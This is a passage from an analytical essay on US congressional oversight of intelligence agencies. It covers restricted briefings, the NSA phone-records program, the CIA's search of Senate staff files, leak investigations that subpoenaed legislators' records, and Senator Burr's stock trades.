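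Urgency could not justify the restriction for long, either. It might have excused a few weeks' delay in October 2001, when officials feared a second attack. But Bush renewed the program about every 45 days, so he had more than thirty chances before December 2005 to brief more members of Congress. If the 180-day review had existed and had applied to collection programs, he would have had to justify the restriction eight times.

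The administration's best argument was the danger to the country. Cheney warned Comey that refusing to recertify the program would risk "thousands" of lives. An enemy who knew how the NSA found its targets could also have evaded it. But that is a reason to protect technical methods, and the committees were already protecting many of them. Rockefeller wanted to ask a lawyer whether the program was legal. The inspectors general found that excessive secrecy also harmed the executive branch by keeping the Justice Department from properly reviewing the program's legality in its first years.

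Limiting briefings to eight leaders is easier to justify for a rescue that will be over in a week than for a program that runs for years, because a legal or technical error has more time to do harm in the longer program.

### Iran and Venezuela

Recently, the White House has told even the eight leaders less. When American aircraft bombed three Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, it told Republican leaders in advance and gave Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, few details in a brief call. Jim Himes and Mark Warner, the senior Democrats on the two intelligence committees, said they had no notice before the strikes. After the press obtained an early intelligence assessment of the damage, the White House said it would share less classified information with Congress, although nobody had shown that the leak came from Congress.

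In January 2026, American forces seized Venezuelan President Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the administration could not have told Congress beforehand without endangering the mission, and Trump said Congress tends to leak. Schumer said officials had earlier assured him in classified briefings that they were not pursuing regime change. If he is right, the briefings left the leaders worse off, because they had an assurance they could neither check nor repeat.

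The covert-action law probably did not require notice of either operation, because its definition also excludes "traditional" military activities. A separate war powers law requires the president to report to Congress within 48 hours of sending forces into hostilities. Both operations were short and dangerous, so they fit the argument for secrecy much better than the surveillance program did. That argument supports telling as few people as possible, but not choosing them by party. Notifying only the president's allies, as the White House largely did before the Iran strikes, leaves out the leaders most likely to object.

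## What legislators outside the committee could learn: the phone-records program

Nearly 500 members of Congress sit on neither intelligence committee. They vote on the laws that secret programs rely on and on the programs' funding, but they have not spent years approving those programs in private. They could give a second opinion on the committees' judgment, provided they can find out what they are voting on. In 2010 and again in 2011, Congress renewed the law the NSA was using to collect records of almost all Americans' phone calls, and most of those who voted knew little or nothing about the collection.

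### The rules on asking

House rules allow HPSCI to share classified information with any other committee or representative, on conditions HPSCI sets, but don't require it to. A representative who wants to read a file asks the committee, which decides by majority vote. Under the committee's rules in recent Congresses, the vote is recorded, and members are to consider how sensitive the material is, how likely the applicant is to disclose it, and whether she sits on a committee with an interest in the subject. If they approve the request, she must show that she has sworn the House secrecy oath and promise in writing not to discuss the material with anyone outside the committee and the executive branch. Read literally, that promise bars two representatives outside the committee who have read the same file from discussing it with each other.

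SSCI has similar discretion under its founding resolution. It must keep a written record of what information each senator received, and a senator who receives a secret this way may reveal it only in a closed session of the Senate.

The Defense Department's special access programs, the military equivalent of controlled access programs, have different reporting rules. The department reports on them each year to the Armed Services and Appropriations committees and must normally notify those committees thirty days before it starts a new one. The secretary of defense may waive the normal report if he determines that the report would harm national security. He then informs only the chair and ranking member of each committee, usually eight people in total.

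| Material | Who normally receives it | How another member can get it |
|---|---|---|
| HPSCI's files | HPSCI | A committee vote, an oath and a written promise |
| SSCI's files | SSCI | SSCI may share them and must record who received them |
| Defense special access programs | Armed Services and Appropriations committees | The reporting law gives no right to them |
| Waived special access programs | The chairs and ranking members of those committees | The reporting law gives no right to them |

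For a waived program, even most members of the responsible committees would not know that there was a file to ask for.

### What members could read before they voted

Section 215 of the Patriot Act let the government obtain business records, with a court's approval, if they were relevant to an authorized national security investigation. From 2006 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court accepted that nearly everyone's call records were relevant, because analysts might later need to search them. The court's opinions were secret, and few people reading the statute would have guessed that it allowed this.

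In December 2009 the Justice Department gave both intelligence committees a short classified paper on the program and asked them to open it to every member of Congress. Both did, but they notified members only the day before each chamber voted on renewal. SSCI's leaders wrote to their colleagues on February 23, 2010, and the Senate passed the renewal on February 24. HPSCI's chairman wrote on February 24, and the House voted 315 to 97 for renewal on February 25.

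The department sent an updated version in February 2011, with the same request and a list of conditions. According to the letters from the U.S. Department of Justice (2011), members could read the paper only in the committee's offices and for a limited period. They could not copy it or take their notes away, and committee staff had to be present throughout. Staff of the intelligence and judiciary committees and of the party leaders could read it if they had clearances, but members' personal aides could not. Executive officials would be nearby at set times to answer questions.

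The five pages disclosed the main fact, that court orders covered records of "substantially all" the calls that certain companies handled, including calls made entirely within the United States. They also disclosed the program's violations of the court's rules, which came to light in 2009. But the agencies had written the paper, and readers could not test its claims, such as the claim that the program was a unique tool for finding terrorist plots. After the program became public, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, tested that claim. In January 2014 it reported that it could not find one case in which the phone records had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States.

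The agencies' control over the summary mattered in another case too. In 2011 the surveillance court found parts of a different NSA program unlawful. According to Lawfare, the administration's paper for members on the law behind that program presented the court's objections as an illustration of how well the safeguards worked. A member who read the 86-page ruling might have come away with a different impression.

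### What HPSCI did in 2011

SSCI opened the 2011 paper to all senators. HPSCI, then under Mike Rogers, a Michigan Republican, did not pass it on to the House. Two years later the committee confirmed to the office of Representative Justin Amash, another Michigan Republican, that it had withheld the paper "in its own discretion", according to the International Business Times' *NSA FISA Metadata Program*. The committee's spokeswoman would not say whether members had voted on withholding the paper or Rogers had decided alone, according to a Washington Post report reprinted in Equipo Nizkor's *House panel withheld document on NSA surveillance program from members* (2013).

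Her defense was that the paper did not fully explain the programs, so the committee had instead invited all 435 members to classified briefings that covered the same material in more detail, with officials there to answer questions. A good briefing can be more useful than five pages that nobody may copy. But Amash compared these briefings to "a game of 20 questions", since members who had not heard of the program did not know what to ask about. *Mike Rogers Continues to Thwart Fully Informed Representative Government* (2013), a post on the surveillance and national security blog emptywheel, quotes an account of a member who kept rewording one question and got a real answer only at the third or fourth briefing. emptywheel also argued that Rogers had never told members what the 2011 briefings were about, so few had any reason to go.

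Representatives who served in 2010 had a chance to read the earlier paper, but those first elected that November did not. emptywheel (2013) counted 65 of these new members among the votes for renewal, which passed the House in May 2011 by 250 to 153. Renewal would have failed if 49 of them had voted against it. Nobody can say how many would have done so after reading the paper, and new Republicans had other reasons to support a counterterrorism law.

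HPSCI, rather than the executive, kept the information from other members. The executive had asked for wider sharing, partly because it could treat a vote for renewal as approval once every member could read about the program. The Bush White House had used its briefings of a few leaders on warrantless surveillance in the same way. When the American Civil Liberties Union sued, government lawyers argued that Congress had accepted the court's reading of Section 215 by renewing the law unchanged.

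A federal appeals court rejected that argument in May 2015, in *American Civil Liberties Union v. Clapper*, and held that Section 215 did not authorize the program. When Congress renews a law, judges normally presume it knows how courts have interpreted that law. The court pointed out that such interpretations are ordinarily published, so citizens and interest groups can object to them through their representatives. Here the interpretations were secret, and the public had no such opportunity. The judges also noted the limits on reading the paper in 2010 and HPSCI's failure to share it at all in 2011. By withholding it, the committee had weakened the legal defense of a program it supported. The oversight board had already reached a similar conclusion, warning in a passage reprinted by Techdirt (2014) that treating renewal as approval would undermine "the public's ability to know what the law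 is".

Opening the paper to everyone might not have changed much either. Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, entered the Senate in January 2011 and could have read it the next month. In the summer of 2013 he said that the scale of the surveillance had been a revelation to him. Harry Reid, the Senate majority leader, was impatient with such complaints and said that senators had had every opportunity to learn about the programs. They did have the opportunity, but a busy senator gains little from going to a secure room to read something he can't discuss with his staff or use in a debate.

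### Requests and refusals in 2013

*The Guardian* published its first story on the phone records on June 5, 2013, using documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. President Obama replied that Congress oversaw the programs and that members who objected "should speak up". Several members then tried to find out what the programs involved.

Alan Grayson, a Florida Democrat, wrote to HPSCI on June 19 to ask for the surveillance court's opinions and other documents. Just over four weeks later, Rogers told him that the committee had refused by voice vote. Grayson's correspondence appears in a Guardian column critical of the NSA, which Common Dreams (2013) republished. HPSCI's ranking member, Dutch Ruppersberger, told Grayson on the House floor that he was unaware of any such decision. When Grayson's office asked how each member had voted, which a recorded vote would have shown, the committee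 replied that nine Republicans and seven Democrats had attended its July 18 meeting and that the transcript was classified.

Morgan Griffith, a Virginia Republican and a lawyer, wanted to read the court's rulings himself. He wrote to the committee four times between June 25 and July 23, the last time two days before he expected the House to vote on the program. By early August he had received no answer. His office later told The Intercept that the committee let him review information after more than 100 days.

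Jim Langevin, a Rhode Island Democrat on HPSCI, explained the refusals at a town hall that August. He said members like Grayson and Griffith were "not cleared" and that giving them access might compromise security. The first reason is wrong, since HPSCI's own members don't need clearances either. The second could be a fair judgment about a particular person. Grayson believed that the committee's Republicans were punishing him for discussing the press reports on the House floor. The committee had also told his office to stop giving colleagues copies of NSA slides that *The Guardian* had already published, because the slides were still classified. It warned that he could face sanctions.

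The Congressional Research Service's *NSA Surveillance Leaks* (2013) told members of Congress that it could not analyze the content of the leaked documents in detail because they might still be classified. Newspaper readers could therefore discuss the program more freely than the legislators responsible for it.

HPSCI was more forthcoming in meetings it controlled. Rogers held four classified briefings in the two months after the leak. The committee said he also invited all Republican members to further briefings from its staff.

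### The vote of July 24

Amash and John Conyers, a Michigan Democrat, proposed an amendment to the defense spending bill that would have stopped the NSA from collecting the phone records of people not under investigation. Truthdig's *Members of Congress Denied Information About NSA Surveillance* notes that the NSA's director, Keith Alexander, lobbied against it at the last minute. The White House and HPSCI's leaders also opposed it. The House rejected the amendment by 217 votes to 205, so seven changed votes would have passed it. Ninety-four Republicans and 111 Democrats voted for it.

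The vote came only seven weeks after the first story. Information may not be the only reason the result differed from the easy renewal of 2011, since the 2011 bill covered other powers too, and in 2013 members were also hearing from angry constituents. The amendment would also have needed approval from the Senate and the president. Still, most of what the dissenters knew had come from the press, and it was enough to bring nearly half of the voting members to a position that the committee's leaders rejected.

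The dissenters' view held up fairly well. The oversight board and the appeals court both found that the law did not authorize the program, despite the surveillance court's approvals. In June 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection and left the records with the phone companies. Members who had no past approval to defend were quicker to question the program than the committees, which had accepted it for years. Outsiders will not always judge better than the committees, which knew far more about how the program worked.

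### More readers and the risk of leaks

The fear that wider access will lead to more leaks has some basis. In 1974 Representative Michael Harrington, a Massachusetts Democrat outside the subcommittee that oversaw the CIA, read secret testimony about the agency's operations in Chile. He urged other committees to investigate, and the contents of one of his letters reached the *New York Times*. The House Armed Services Committee later cut off his access to its classified files. Defenders of strict limits can fairly cite this case, but the responsible overseers had let the operations pass, and their exposure helped bring about the reforms of the 1970s.

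The phone-records paper, however, is some evidence that more legislators can be told a secret without it leaking. Every member of Congress could read the paper in 2010, and every senator could in 2011, yet the program stayed secret until a contractor revealed it. This evidence is weak because nobody has published a count of how many members went to the reading room, and a paper that few people read is unlikely to leak. It is also of little use in judging special access programs, which far fewer people know about.

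In 2006, after the warrantless surveillance program came to light, Representatives Jeff Flake, an Arizona Republican, and Adam Schiff introduced a bill to make HPSCI share information with other House committees unless doing so would reveal sensitive sources or methods. Schiff, who was not yet on HPSCI, complained that members had to rely on "the morning paper" to learn about programs they were supposed to oversee, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *House Bill Would Open Up Intelligence Oversight*. The bill went to the Rules Committee instead of HPSCI, which may have helped its chances, but it did not become law.

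Its exception could have covered the phone records, which the Justice Department's paper placed among the government's most sensitive collection programs. Sharing information with other committees may also be too narrow a remedy. The two judiciary committees received briefings and court orders on the phone program, but it continued. Their members were under the same restrictions as everyone else who knew about the program.

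A different design would let a tenth of the House, 44 members, require HPSCI to open a file to two or three representatives they chose. Neither the chair nor a majority could refuse, and the number of readers would stay small. Those representatives would need the underlying documents, the help of a cleared lawyer, and permission to tell the members who sent them whether their concerns were justified. The House could still exclude anyone with a record of leaking. Federal law already grants a similar power for less secret matters. Since 1928, any seven members of the House's main oversight committee have been able to request information from executive agencies, but administrations have resisted such requests, and the courts have not settled whether members can enforce them.

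A minority right would also do nothing for members who don't know there is anything to ask about. The House could require HPSCI to notify every member in writing, some weeks before a vote on a law, whenever the government relies on a secret interpretation of that law. The notice would not have to describe the program. In 2011, it would have given the new representatives a reason to attend the briefings and a first question to ask.

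## When the executive investigates its overseers

HPSCI's warning to Representative Grayson about the NSA slides came from his own chamber, as do party leaders' decisions to remove a member from a committee. Executive officials have more ways than the chamber does to make oversight risky for members and their aides.

| Lever | What officials can do | What stands in their way |
|---|---|---|
| Staff clearances | Delay, suspend or revoke an aide's access | Very little outside the executive branch |
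| Reading rooms and computers | Remove documents, monitor or search the staff's work | Whatever terms the committee has negotiated |
| Leak inquiries | Question members and aides, ask for calendars and lie-detector tests | Members can refuse voluntary requests |
| Communications records | Demand call and email records from phone and internet companies | A company that objects, or a judge in some cases |
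| Withheld reports | Delay or stop reports and briefings | Congress's control of money |
| Prosecution | Charge a member or an aide | Grand juries, courts and the Constitution's protection for legislative work |

Revoking a clearance is the least visible of these methods, because an agency can do it without accusing an aide of a crime. In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a federal employment board could not review the merits of a clearance denial, though it left Congress room to allow such review. In practice, an aide who loses her clearance also loses her committee job, and most of her likely next employers want the same clearance. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then DNI, revoked the clearances of a group of current and former intelligence officials, who held them on much the same terms as committee aides do.

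### The Senate's study of CIA detention

In December 2007 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had destroyed videotapes of its first harsh interrogations. CIA director Michael Hayden assured SSCI that written cables described the sessions just as well, and he let two committee aides read them on nights and weekends. The aides reported in early 2009 that the interrogations had been far harsher than the CIA had told the committee. On March 5, 2009, SSCI voted 14 to 1 to review the whole program. *CIA Detention and Interrogation Report* (Feinstein 2014), a Senate speech Feinstein gave as the committee's chairman, recounts this history.

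SSCI wanted the documents in its own offices, as in earlier investigations. Leon Panetta, the new CIA director, offered to show them to the staff in a CIA building in northern Virginia. Both sides had reasons to compromise. According to the CIA's *Final Report of the Rendition, Detention, and Interrogation Network Agency Accountability Board* (2015), the committee had threatened a subpoena for unredacted papers, and the agency wanted to avoid a long court fight. SSCI eventually got 6.2 million pages without an index, so the staff asked the CIA for a search tool.

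The two sides set their terms in letters but never signed a final agreement. SSCI's leaders wrote on June 2, 2009, that the committee's staff would have a separate network drive. The only CIA employees with access would be technicians, who could not share what they saw without the committee's permission. Panetta replied that CIA staff would also need access for tasks such as loading documents. The letters did not cover what either side could do if it suspected a security breach. Whenever Senate aides logged in, a banner warned them that the CIA might monitor their use and that they had no expectation of privacy.

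In May 2010 the aides noticed that documents they had been reading were gone. Feinstein said CIA personnel first denied removing them, then blamed contractors, and then said the White House had ordered it, which the White House denied. She counted about 870 documents or pages removed in February and another 50 in May. The CIA's board counted 926, all in May, and explained that agency staff had released them by mistake before checking whether the president might claim privilege over them. The agency returned most of them after a White House review and withheld the rest. It apologized, and the White House promised it would not happen again.

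Sometime that year the aides also found drafts of what is now called the Panetta review, an internal CIA summary of the same documents. According to Feinstein, it acknowledged significant wrongdoing. She did not know whether the CIA had released it on purpose or by accident, or whether a whistleblower had. Most of it later disappeared from the network too, but the aides had already made copies.

The review became important in June 2013, when the CIA responded to the committee's 6,300-page study and disputed findings that, Feinstein said, its own reviewers had accepted. Her aides blacked out names and locations and took a printed portion of the review to a safe in a Senate office building. Under the 2009 terms, CIA reviewers were supposed to check documents before they left the site, but the aides did not ask them to. Feinstein argued that the aides had made the same deletions the CIA would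 have made, and that the CIA had destroyed tapes and removed files before and might do so again. Her worry was reasonable, but the aides had not followed the agreed procedure.

### The search of January 2014

Late in 2013 Feinstein asked the CIA for the complete Panetta review, and agency lawyers began to suspect that her staff already had part of it. Between January 9 and 12, 2014, two of these lawyers had the drive used by the committee's Democratic staff searched for the review by three technicians, who found it. The lawyers also asked another CIA unit to check its monitoring data to see who had opened or printed the files.

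On January 14, CIA director John Brennan ordered the work to stop. The next day he told Feinstein and the vice chairman, Saxby Chambliss, about the search. The agency's Office of Security continued because, according to the board, the official in charge thought Brennan's order covered only a proposed joint investigation with the Senate. The office ran a keyword search on all of the Democratic staff's emails on the network and read some of them. The board put the number read at five and said none had any substance.

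On February 7 the CIA's acting general counsel reported the Senate aides to the Justice Department for possible computer crimes. The CIA's inspector general, David Buckley, had just reported CIA officers to the department. Feinstein told the Senate that the acting general counsel had been the chief lawyer for the unit that ran the interrogation program, and that the committee's study named him more than 1,600 times. She called his referral "a potential effort to intimidate this staff".

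Feinstein gave that speech on March 11, after trying for two months to settle the matter privately. She had sent Brennan two letters, one with twelve questions, and he had answered none of the questions. Brennan publicly denied that the CIA had hacked into Senate computers.

Buckley largely vindicated Feinstein. The CIA Office of Inspector General's *Report of Investigation Agency Access to the SSCI Shared Drive on RDINet* (2014) found that five employees had improperly accessed the Democratic staff's files and that the technicians had shown a "lack of candor" about it. It also found no factual basis for the criminal report against the Senate aides, whom the CIA had suspected of exploiting a flaw in the search tool. The flaw had existed since 2009, but according to passages of Buckley's report quoted by emptywheel (2015), a Senate aide had told the CIA about it in November 2012. Brennan apologized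 to Feinstein and Chambliss.

He also appointed the accountability board, which disagreed with Buckley on almost every point. Three of its five members were CIA officers. The other two were Evan Bayh, who had sat on SSCI when the study began, and Bob Bauer, who had been White House counsel during the 2010 dispute over the removed documents. The board noted that CIA staff had often searched the Senate side of the network, sometimes because Senate aides asked them to. It concluded that the five employees had acted reasonably and recommended no discipline.

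The board was right that the terms were vague. But it judged the employees as protectors of a CIA computer system that also held the files of investigators examining the CIA. The lawyers could have asked the committee how it got the review before searching for the document, but Feinstein said that nobody at the CIA ever asked.

The Justice Department prosecuted no one on either side. One reason, a Senate aide told PBS, was that the staff's computers were on a CIA network that the agency was allowed to monitor. Buckley left the CIA in January 2015, for reasons the agency called unrelated, and Brennan stayed until the end of the Obama administration. The CIA's actions did not stop the committee from publishing a summary of its study on December 9, 2014. When Republicans took over the Senate the next month, SSCI's new chairman, Richard Burr, asked executive agencies to return their copies of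 the full study. Government Executive (2016) reported that the CIA inspector general's office no longer had its copy, and Feinstein asked Brennan to replace it.

### Leak inquiries in 2002 and 2017

In June 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees were jointly investigating what the agencies had missed before the September 11 attacks. Hours after Hayden, then the NSA's director, testified in a closed session, CNN reported on two messages that his agency had intercepted the day before the attacks and translated the day after. Vice President Cheney complained to the committees' chairmen, Bob Graham and Porter Goss, who asked the Justice Department to investigate the leak.

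FBI agents questioned nearly all of the committees' 37 members and asked many of them to take lie-detector tests, which most refused. In August the FBI asked seventeen senators for phone records and calendars. The committees were investigating the FBI at the time, so its agents were collecting information about the people who would judge its performance. The Justice Department charged no one. It referred Senator Richard Shelby, who denied leaking classified information, to the Senate's ethics committee, which closed the case in 2005 without taking action. The joint inquiry still issued a highly critical report, so the FBI's questions don't seem to have softened it much.

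Fifteen years later, after newspapers published classified information in 2017, prosecutors demanded and got records from phone and internet companies, without asking the people concerned, to find out who had been in contact with the reporters. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the Department of Justice's Issuance of Compulsory Process* (2024) found that prosecutors had sought the records of two members of Congress, both Democrats, and 43 congressional aides. Of the aides, 21 worked for Democrats, 20 worked for Republicans and two held nonpartisan jobs. Nearly all the demands were for records of who had contacted whom and when, not the content of the messages.

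The report does not name the two members, but Adam Schiff and Eric Swalwell, both on HPSCI, had said that the department subpoenaed their data, according to The Intercept (2024). Court documents indicate that one of the aides was Kash Patel, who worked for HPSCI's Republican majority at the time and later became the FBI's director, according to the Washington Examiner's *DOJ admonished for subpoenaing records of aides and reporters, including Patel*. One of the leaks concerned the surveillance of Carter Page, so prosecutors were collecting records on people from both parties while HPSCI's Republicans and Democrats were fighting over that surveillance in early 2018.

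Prosecutors suspected most of the aides only because they had received the information through their jobs shortly before it appeared in the press. They suspected the two members for the same reason and because a committee employee had named them as possible leakers. The employee offered no evidence, and the department later concluded that the claim had little support. Prosecutors charged nobody with leaking in any of the four investigations that the inspector general reviewed.

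Most of the people under suspicion could not have known that the department had demanded their records, because it obtained 40 court orders that barred companies from telling their customers. It renewed about 30 of the orders, some for up to four years, and never told the judges that the records belonged to members of Congress or their staff. In August 2021, two months after the press reported the demands, it renewed an order covering an aide whom investigators had already decided was probably not the leaker.

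The rules also gave Congress less protection than the press. Prosecutors had to exhaust other reasonable methods before they sought a reporter's records, but no such rule applied to legislators' records. Prosecutors demanded the congressional records about three years before the reporters' records.

The inspector general found no evidence that the career prosecutors had political motives. He still concluded that the practice could discourage oversight, because it exposed people to investigation for doing their jobs. An aide who asks for a sensitive file becomes a suspect if its contents leak, so it is safer for aides to read less. Even communications records that omit the content can show which officials have been confiding in a committee, so a whistleblower may decide not to call.

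### The case for investigating Congress

The same leak investigations also produced the executive's best argument for being able to examine congressional records. One demand covered James Wolfe, SSCI's director of security, who was responsible for protecting the committee's secrets. His records showed extensive contact with a reporter who covered national security. In October 2018 he pleaded guilty to lying to FBI agents about his contacts with reporters, but not to leaking. If prosecutors could never examine congressional records, an aide like Wolfe would be almost impossible to catch, and agencies would have good reason to tell the committees less.

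Prosecutors also treated Congress much as they treated executive officials who had seen the same information, seeking both groups' records on the same kind of evidence. A leak can expose a source or a method whoever the leaker is. But members of Congress, unlike agency officials, are responsible for overseeing the Justice Department, and the inspector general thought the department should have weighed that difference before demanding the records.

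### The senators' call records

In 2025 Republicans learned that Jack Smith, the special counsel who had prosecuted Donald Trump over the 2020 election, had obtained phone records of senators whom Trump and his allies were calling around January 6, 2021. The records showed the time and length of calls, but not what anyone said. AP's *Republican lawmakers grill telecom officials over phone records access in Trump investigation* (2026) cites Senator Chuck Grassley's count of 20 current or former Republican members of Congress whose records Smith's office subpoenaed. Smith testified that he would have sought Democrats' records if Trump had called Democrats, and a former prosecutor told the senators that collecting such records was routine.

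In July 2026, Grassley made a more serious claim that Smith's team had read text messages sent by 44 members. Townhall's *ACLJ Sues the FBI to Expose Its Lies and Spying* (2026), a column by a conservative legal group that is suing the FBI, contrasts this with Smith's sworn denial that he had requested the content of members' texts. Both the claim and the denial could be true if the messages came from the phones of people the members had texted.

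Smith was investigating an election, not a leak about a secret program, but the Senate responded with the strongest legal protection that either chamber has tried. A provision that Trump signed on November 12, 2025, required phone and internet companies to tell the Senate when anyone demanded data on senators or their staff. Senators could sue for $500,000 per violation if investigators obtained the data without their knowledge. The provision applied back to January 2022, so eight Republican senators could have sued immediately.

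A week later, the House voted 426 to 0 to repeal it. Senate Republicans resisted, although John Thune, the majority leader, offered to send any damages to the Treasury. In January 2026 the House voted 427 to 0 to attach the repeal to spending bills that Congress needed to pass within days, according to Bloomberg Government's *House to Jam Senate by Repealing Power to Sue Over Probe* (2026). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, one of the eight, sued Smith in federal court that September. Roll Call's *Blackburn sues Jack Smith over phone records* (2026) reported that she alleged he had obtained her records unconstitutionally and also challenged his appointment.

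### Reports that stopped arriving

An agency that suspects a committee of leaking can also tell it less. Gabbard's office stopped sending intelligence reports to members and their staff for a few days after the Iran strikes of June 2025, and again after the capture of Nicolás Maduro in January 2026. Her team had accused lawmakers of leaking. These accounts come from people briefed on the matter and appear in *'Little lily pads'*, a Reuters investigation published by The Straits Times. Her office also stopped briefing Congress on threats to elections in 2025. Jay Clayton, who became DNI in August 2026, has resumed those briefings.

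The pauses were short, but they came just when members most needed to know whether the operations had worked and what might follow. The Reuters report also cites two former officials and a current one who said that some analysts now avoid writing assessments that contradict the White House, for fear of retaliation. That change would be harder to reverse than the pauses, because a committee would have no withheld report to demand.

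Members of the two committees have also faced investigation. In November 2025 six Democratic lawmakers, including Mark Kelly of SSCI and Jason Crow of HPSCI, released a video telling service members that they could refuse illegal orders. Trump accused them of sedition. The FBI sought to interview them, and the Pentagon moved to punish Kelly, a retired Navy captain. In February 2026 a grand jury in Washington declined to indict the lawmakers. The video was public speech rather than committee work, but members who oversee the military and the intelligence agencies could see that angering the president might lead to investigation or punishment.

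### Which protections held

Separate computer systems are the simplest protection. During the detention study, SSCI read CIA documents and kept its own notes and drafts on a network the CIA owned, which let the CIA remove documents and search the staff's files. SSCI relied on a promise in a letter, which protected it less than control of the equipment would have. Congress's own classified networks are generally outside the monitoring that agencies use on their employees, according to a July 2014 letter from the DNI that emptywheel quoted. A committee can keep its notes and drafts on its own machines and still read an agency's documents at the agency's site.

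Inspectors general did better than might be expected at establishing what happened, but they depend on others to act on their findings. Buckley investigated his own agency and cleared the Senate's aides of its accusation, but his findings led to no punishment. His counterpart at the Justice Department disclosed how prosecutors had treated Congress, though only seven years after the first demands for records.

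Notice gives the target time to object, and press cases show that this can work. When prosecutors sought a CNN reporter's work emails, CNN's parent company knew of the demand, fought it in court and got it narrowed. After the *New York Times*' lawyers learned of a similar order, the department withdrew it. Legislators had no such chance when the companies holding their records were under gag orders. The Senate's 2025 provision would have given senators that chance, but it did not cover the House. According to Bloomberg Government, senators could not claim damages if they were the target of an investigation, so the provision would have been least useful to a senator whom prosecutors suspected of leaking.

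The Constitution says that members shall not be "questioned in any other Place" for speech or debate in Congress. In *Gravel v. United States* (1972), the Supreme Court extended this protection to aides doing legislative work, but not to a senator's arrangements to have secret papers published privately. After the FBI searched a congressman's office in 2006, an appeals court ruled that agents should have let him claim the privilege before they read his legislative papers. A member who doesn't know about a search cannot claim the privilege. Feinstein thought the CIA's search might have violated the clause, but no court considered the question. The clause did protect the speech in which she publicly described the secret dispute.

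Judges have been a weaker check than they could be. Prosecutors can subpoena call records without a judge's approval, though they need a court order to bar the phone company from telling the customer. Since September 2024 the Justice Department has required prosecutors to tell the judge when such an order would delay notice to a member of Congress or an aide. They must also alert the department's leaders before seeking the records. A later attorney general can change these internal policies, which still do not require prosecutors to try other methods first. Congress could write both rules into law and add that third requirement.

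No comparable rule protects the flow of reports, so Congress's best way to protect it is through its control of funding. HPSCI's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar agencies from hiding financial information from the committees, according to ExecutiveGov. It would not help a committee whose reports stop arriving during a crisis.

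## Legislators who could profit from the program

In May 2020, FBI agents seized the cellphone of SSCI's chairman, Richard Burr of North Carolina. They were investigating his stock sales, not a leak as in the inquiries of 2002 and 2017. Burr had sold most of his shares that February, while he was receiving briefings on the coronavirus and a week before the stock market began to collapse.

A member of a cleared committee can trade on secret information, as the FBI suspected Burr had done. A member who owns shares in a company that a secret program pays also has a reason to want the program to grow, even if she never trades on what she hears. Share ownership is the greater threat to a committee's independence, but Congress's rules mainly aim to stop members from trading on what they learn.

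### Richard Burr's stock sales

On January 31, 2020, Burr took a phone call that lasted less than two minutes. Within half an hour he told his broker to sell about $110,000 of shares in an insurer and a telecommunications company. Less than four hours later, the White House announced a ban on travelers who had recently been in China. When the government released the court papers, it blacked out the caller's name and most of what was said on the call.

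The larger sale came on February 13, a day after the Dow Jones closed at a record high. Burr sold shares in 33 transactions while health officials were briefing him daily, according to The Week's *FBI serves search warrant on Sen. Richard Burr amid stock sale investigation*. The share of his portfolio in stocks fell from about 83 percent to about 3 percent, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department seized Sen. Burr’s phone over ‘well-timed stock sales’* (2022). The FBI's figures for that day, including his wife's retirement account, add up to about $1.07 million. ProPublica, citing a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) filing, put his February sales at more than $1.6 million. The market began to fall on February 20. The FBI estimated that he had avoided more than $87,000 in losses and made a profit of more than $164,000.

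His public and private statements about the virus differed. In a February 7 article, he and another senator wrote that the country was "better prepared than ever before" for such threats. On February 27, he was recorded telling a private group in Washington that the disease was "probably more akin to the 1918 pandemic".

Burr's brother-in-law, Gerald Fauth, also sold stock on February 13. Burr called him for 50 seconds that morning, and Fauth called a broker the next minute. Fauth then sold about $159,000 of shares held in his wife's account.

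Burr said that he had relied only on public news, mainly CNBC's reports from Asia, and asked the Senate's ethics committee to review his trades. He stepped aside as chairman the day after agents took his phone. *As probe into Senate stock sales heats up, Richard Burr steps down* (Mashayekhi, 2020) described the resignation as temporary, but he never returned to the post. SSCI had not yet published the last volume of its Russia inquiry, so the Justice Department had a criminal case open against the chairman of a committee that was investigating the president's campaign. No public evidence suggests that the department acted because of the Russia inquiry, and Burr's trades were ample cause to investigate him. But the executive can more easily remove a committee's chairman if he has given prosecutors a reason to look at his finances.

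Burr announced on January 19, 2021 that the Justice Department had finished its investigation (Simpson, *Sen. Burr Says DOJ Won't Charge Him Over Stock Sales*, 2021). The SEC was still investigating him and Fauth that autumn. It closed both cases without action in January 2023, days after Burr left the Senate, and Fauth's lawyer said the agency had found no insider trading (Salisbury Post, *Burr says SEC probe into trading over with ‘no action’*, 2023). The SEC declined to comment (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Senator Burr Says SEC Won’t Take Action on His Stock Trades*, 2023).

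### Why such a trade is hard to prosecute

Neither agency publicly explained its decision, but the legal test suggests several reasons. Prosecutors had to show that Burr knowingly traded, with intent to defraud, on important nonpublic information he got through his office. By mid-February, newspapers were covering the epidemic in China heavily. Burr had given his broker several reasons for selling, including a long rise in share prices, Bernie Sanders's success in the Democratic primaries, and American companies' dependence on Chinese suppliers. He also mentioned the virus but no briefing, and an investor who only followed the news could have given the same reasons.

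Chris Collins, a New York representative, pleaded guilty in 2019 to charges in an insider-trading case. He sat on the board of a drug company and learned by email that its main drug had failed in a trial, which almost nobody else knew. He called his son, who sold his shares before the company announced the result. Collins learned this single fact as a company director. A senator's briefings, by contrast, usually add to what he already knows, and no one can say afterward which part made him sell.

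The Constitution's protection for legislative work makes such a case even harder. Prosecutors generally may not use a member's legislative acts as evidence against him, and receiving a committee briefing may well count as one. Prosecutors offered Burr thirty days to review a copy of his phone's contents and claim that protection before any agent read them.

Insider trading by a member would also be harder to prosecute if it involved a classified program, because prosecutors would have to show a jury the secret, or at least a summary of it. The agency that owned the secret would have a large say in whether they could. It could in effect protect a friendly overseer from prosecution by refusing to declassify the evidence, or help convict a hostile one by agreeing to.

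### What the rules require

The Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act of 2012 confirmed that the ban on insider trading applies to members of Congress and their staff. It also requires members to report most trades of more than $1,000, including those of spouses and dependent children, within 30 days of learning of the trade and at most 45 days after it. The usual fee for a late report is $200, and the ethics committees can waive it. Reporters learned of Burr's sales from disclosures the law required, and published the story on March 19, five weeks after the main sale.

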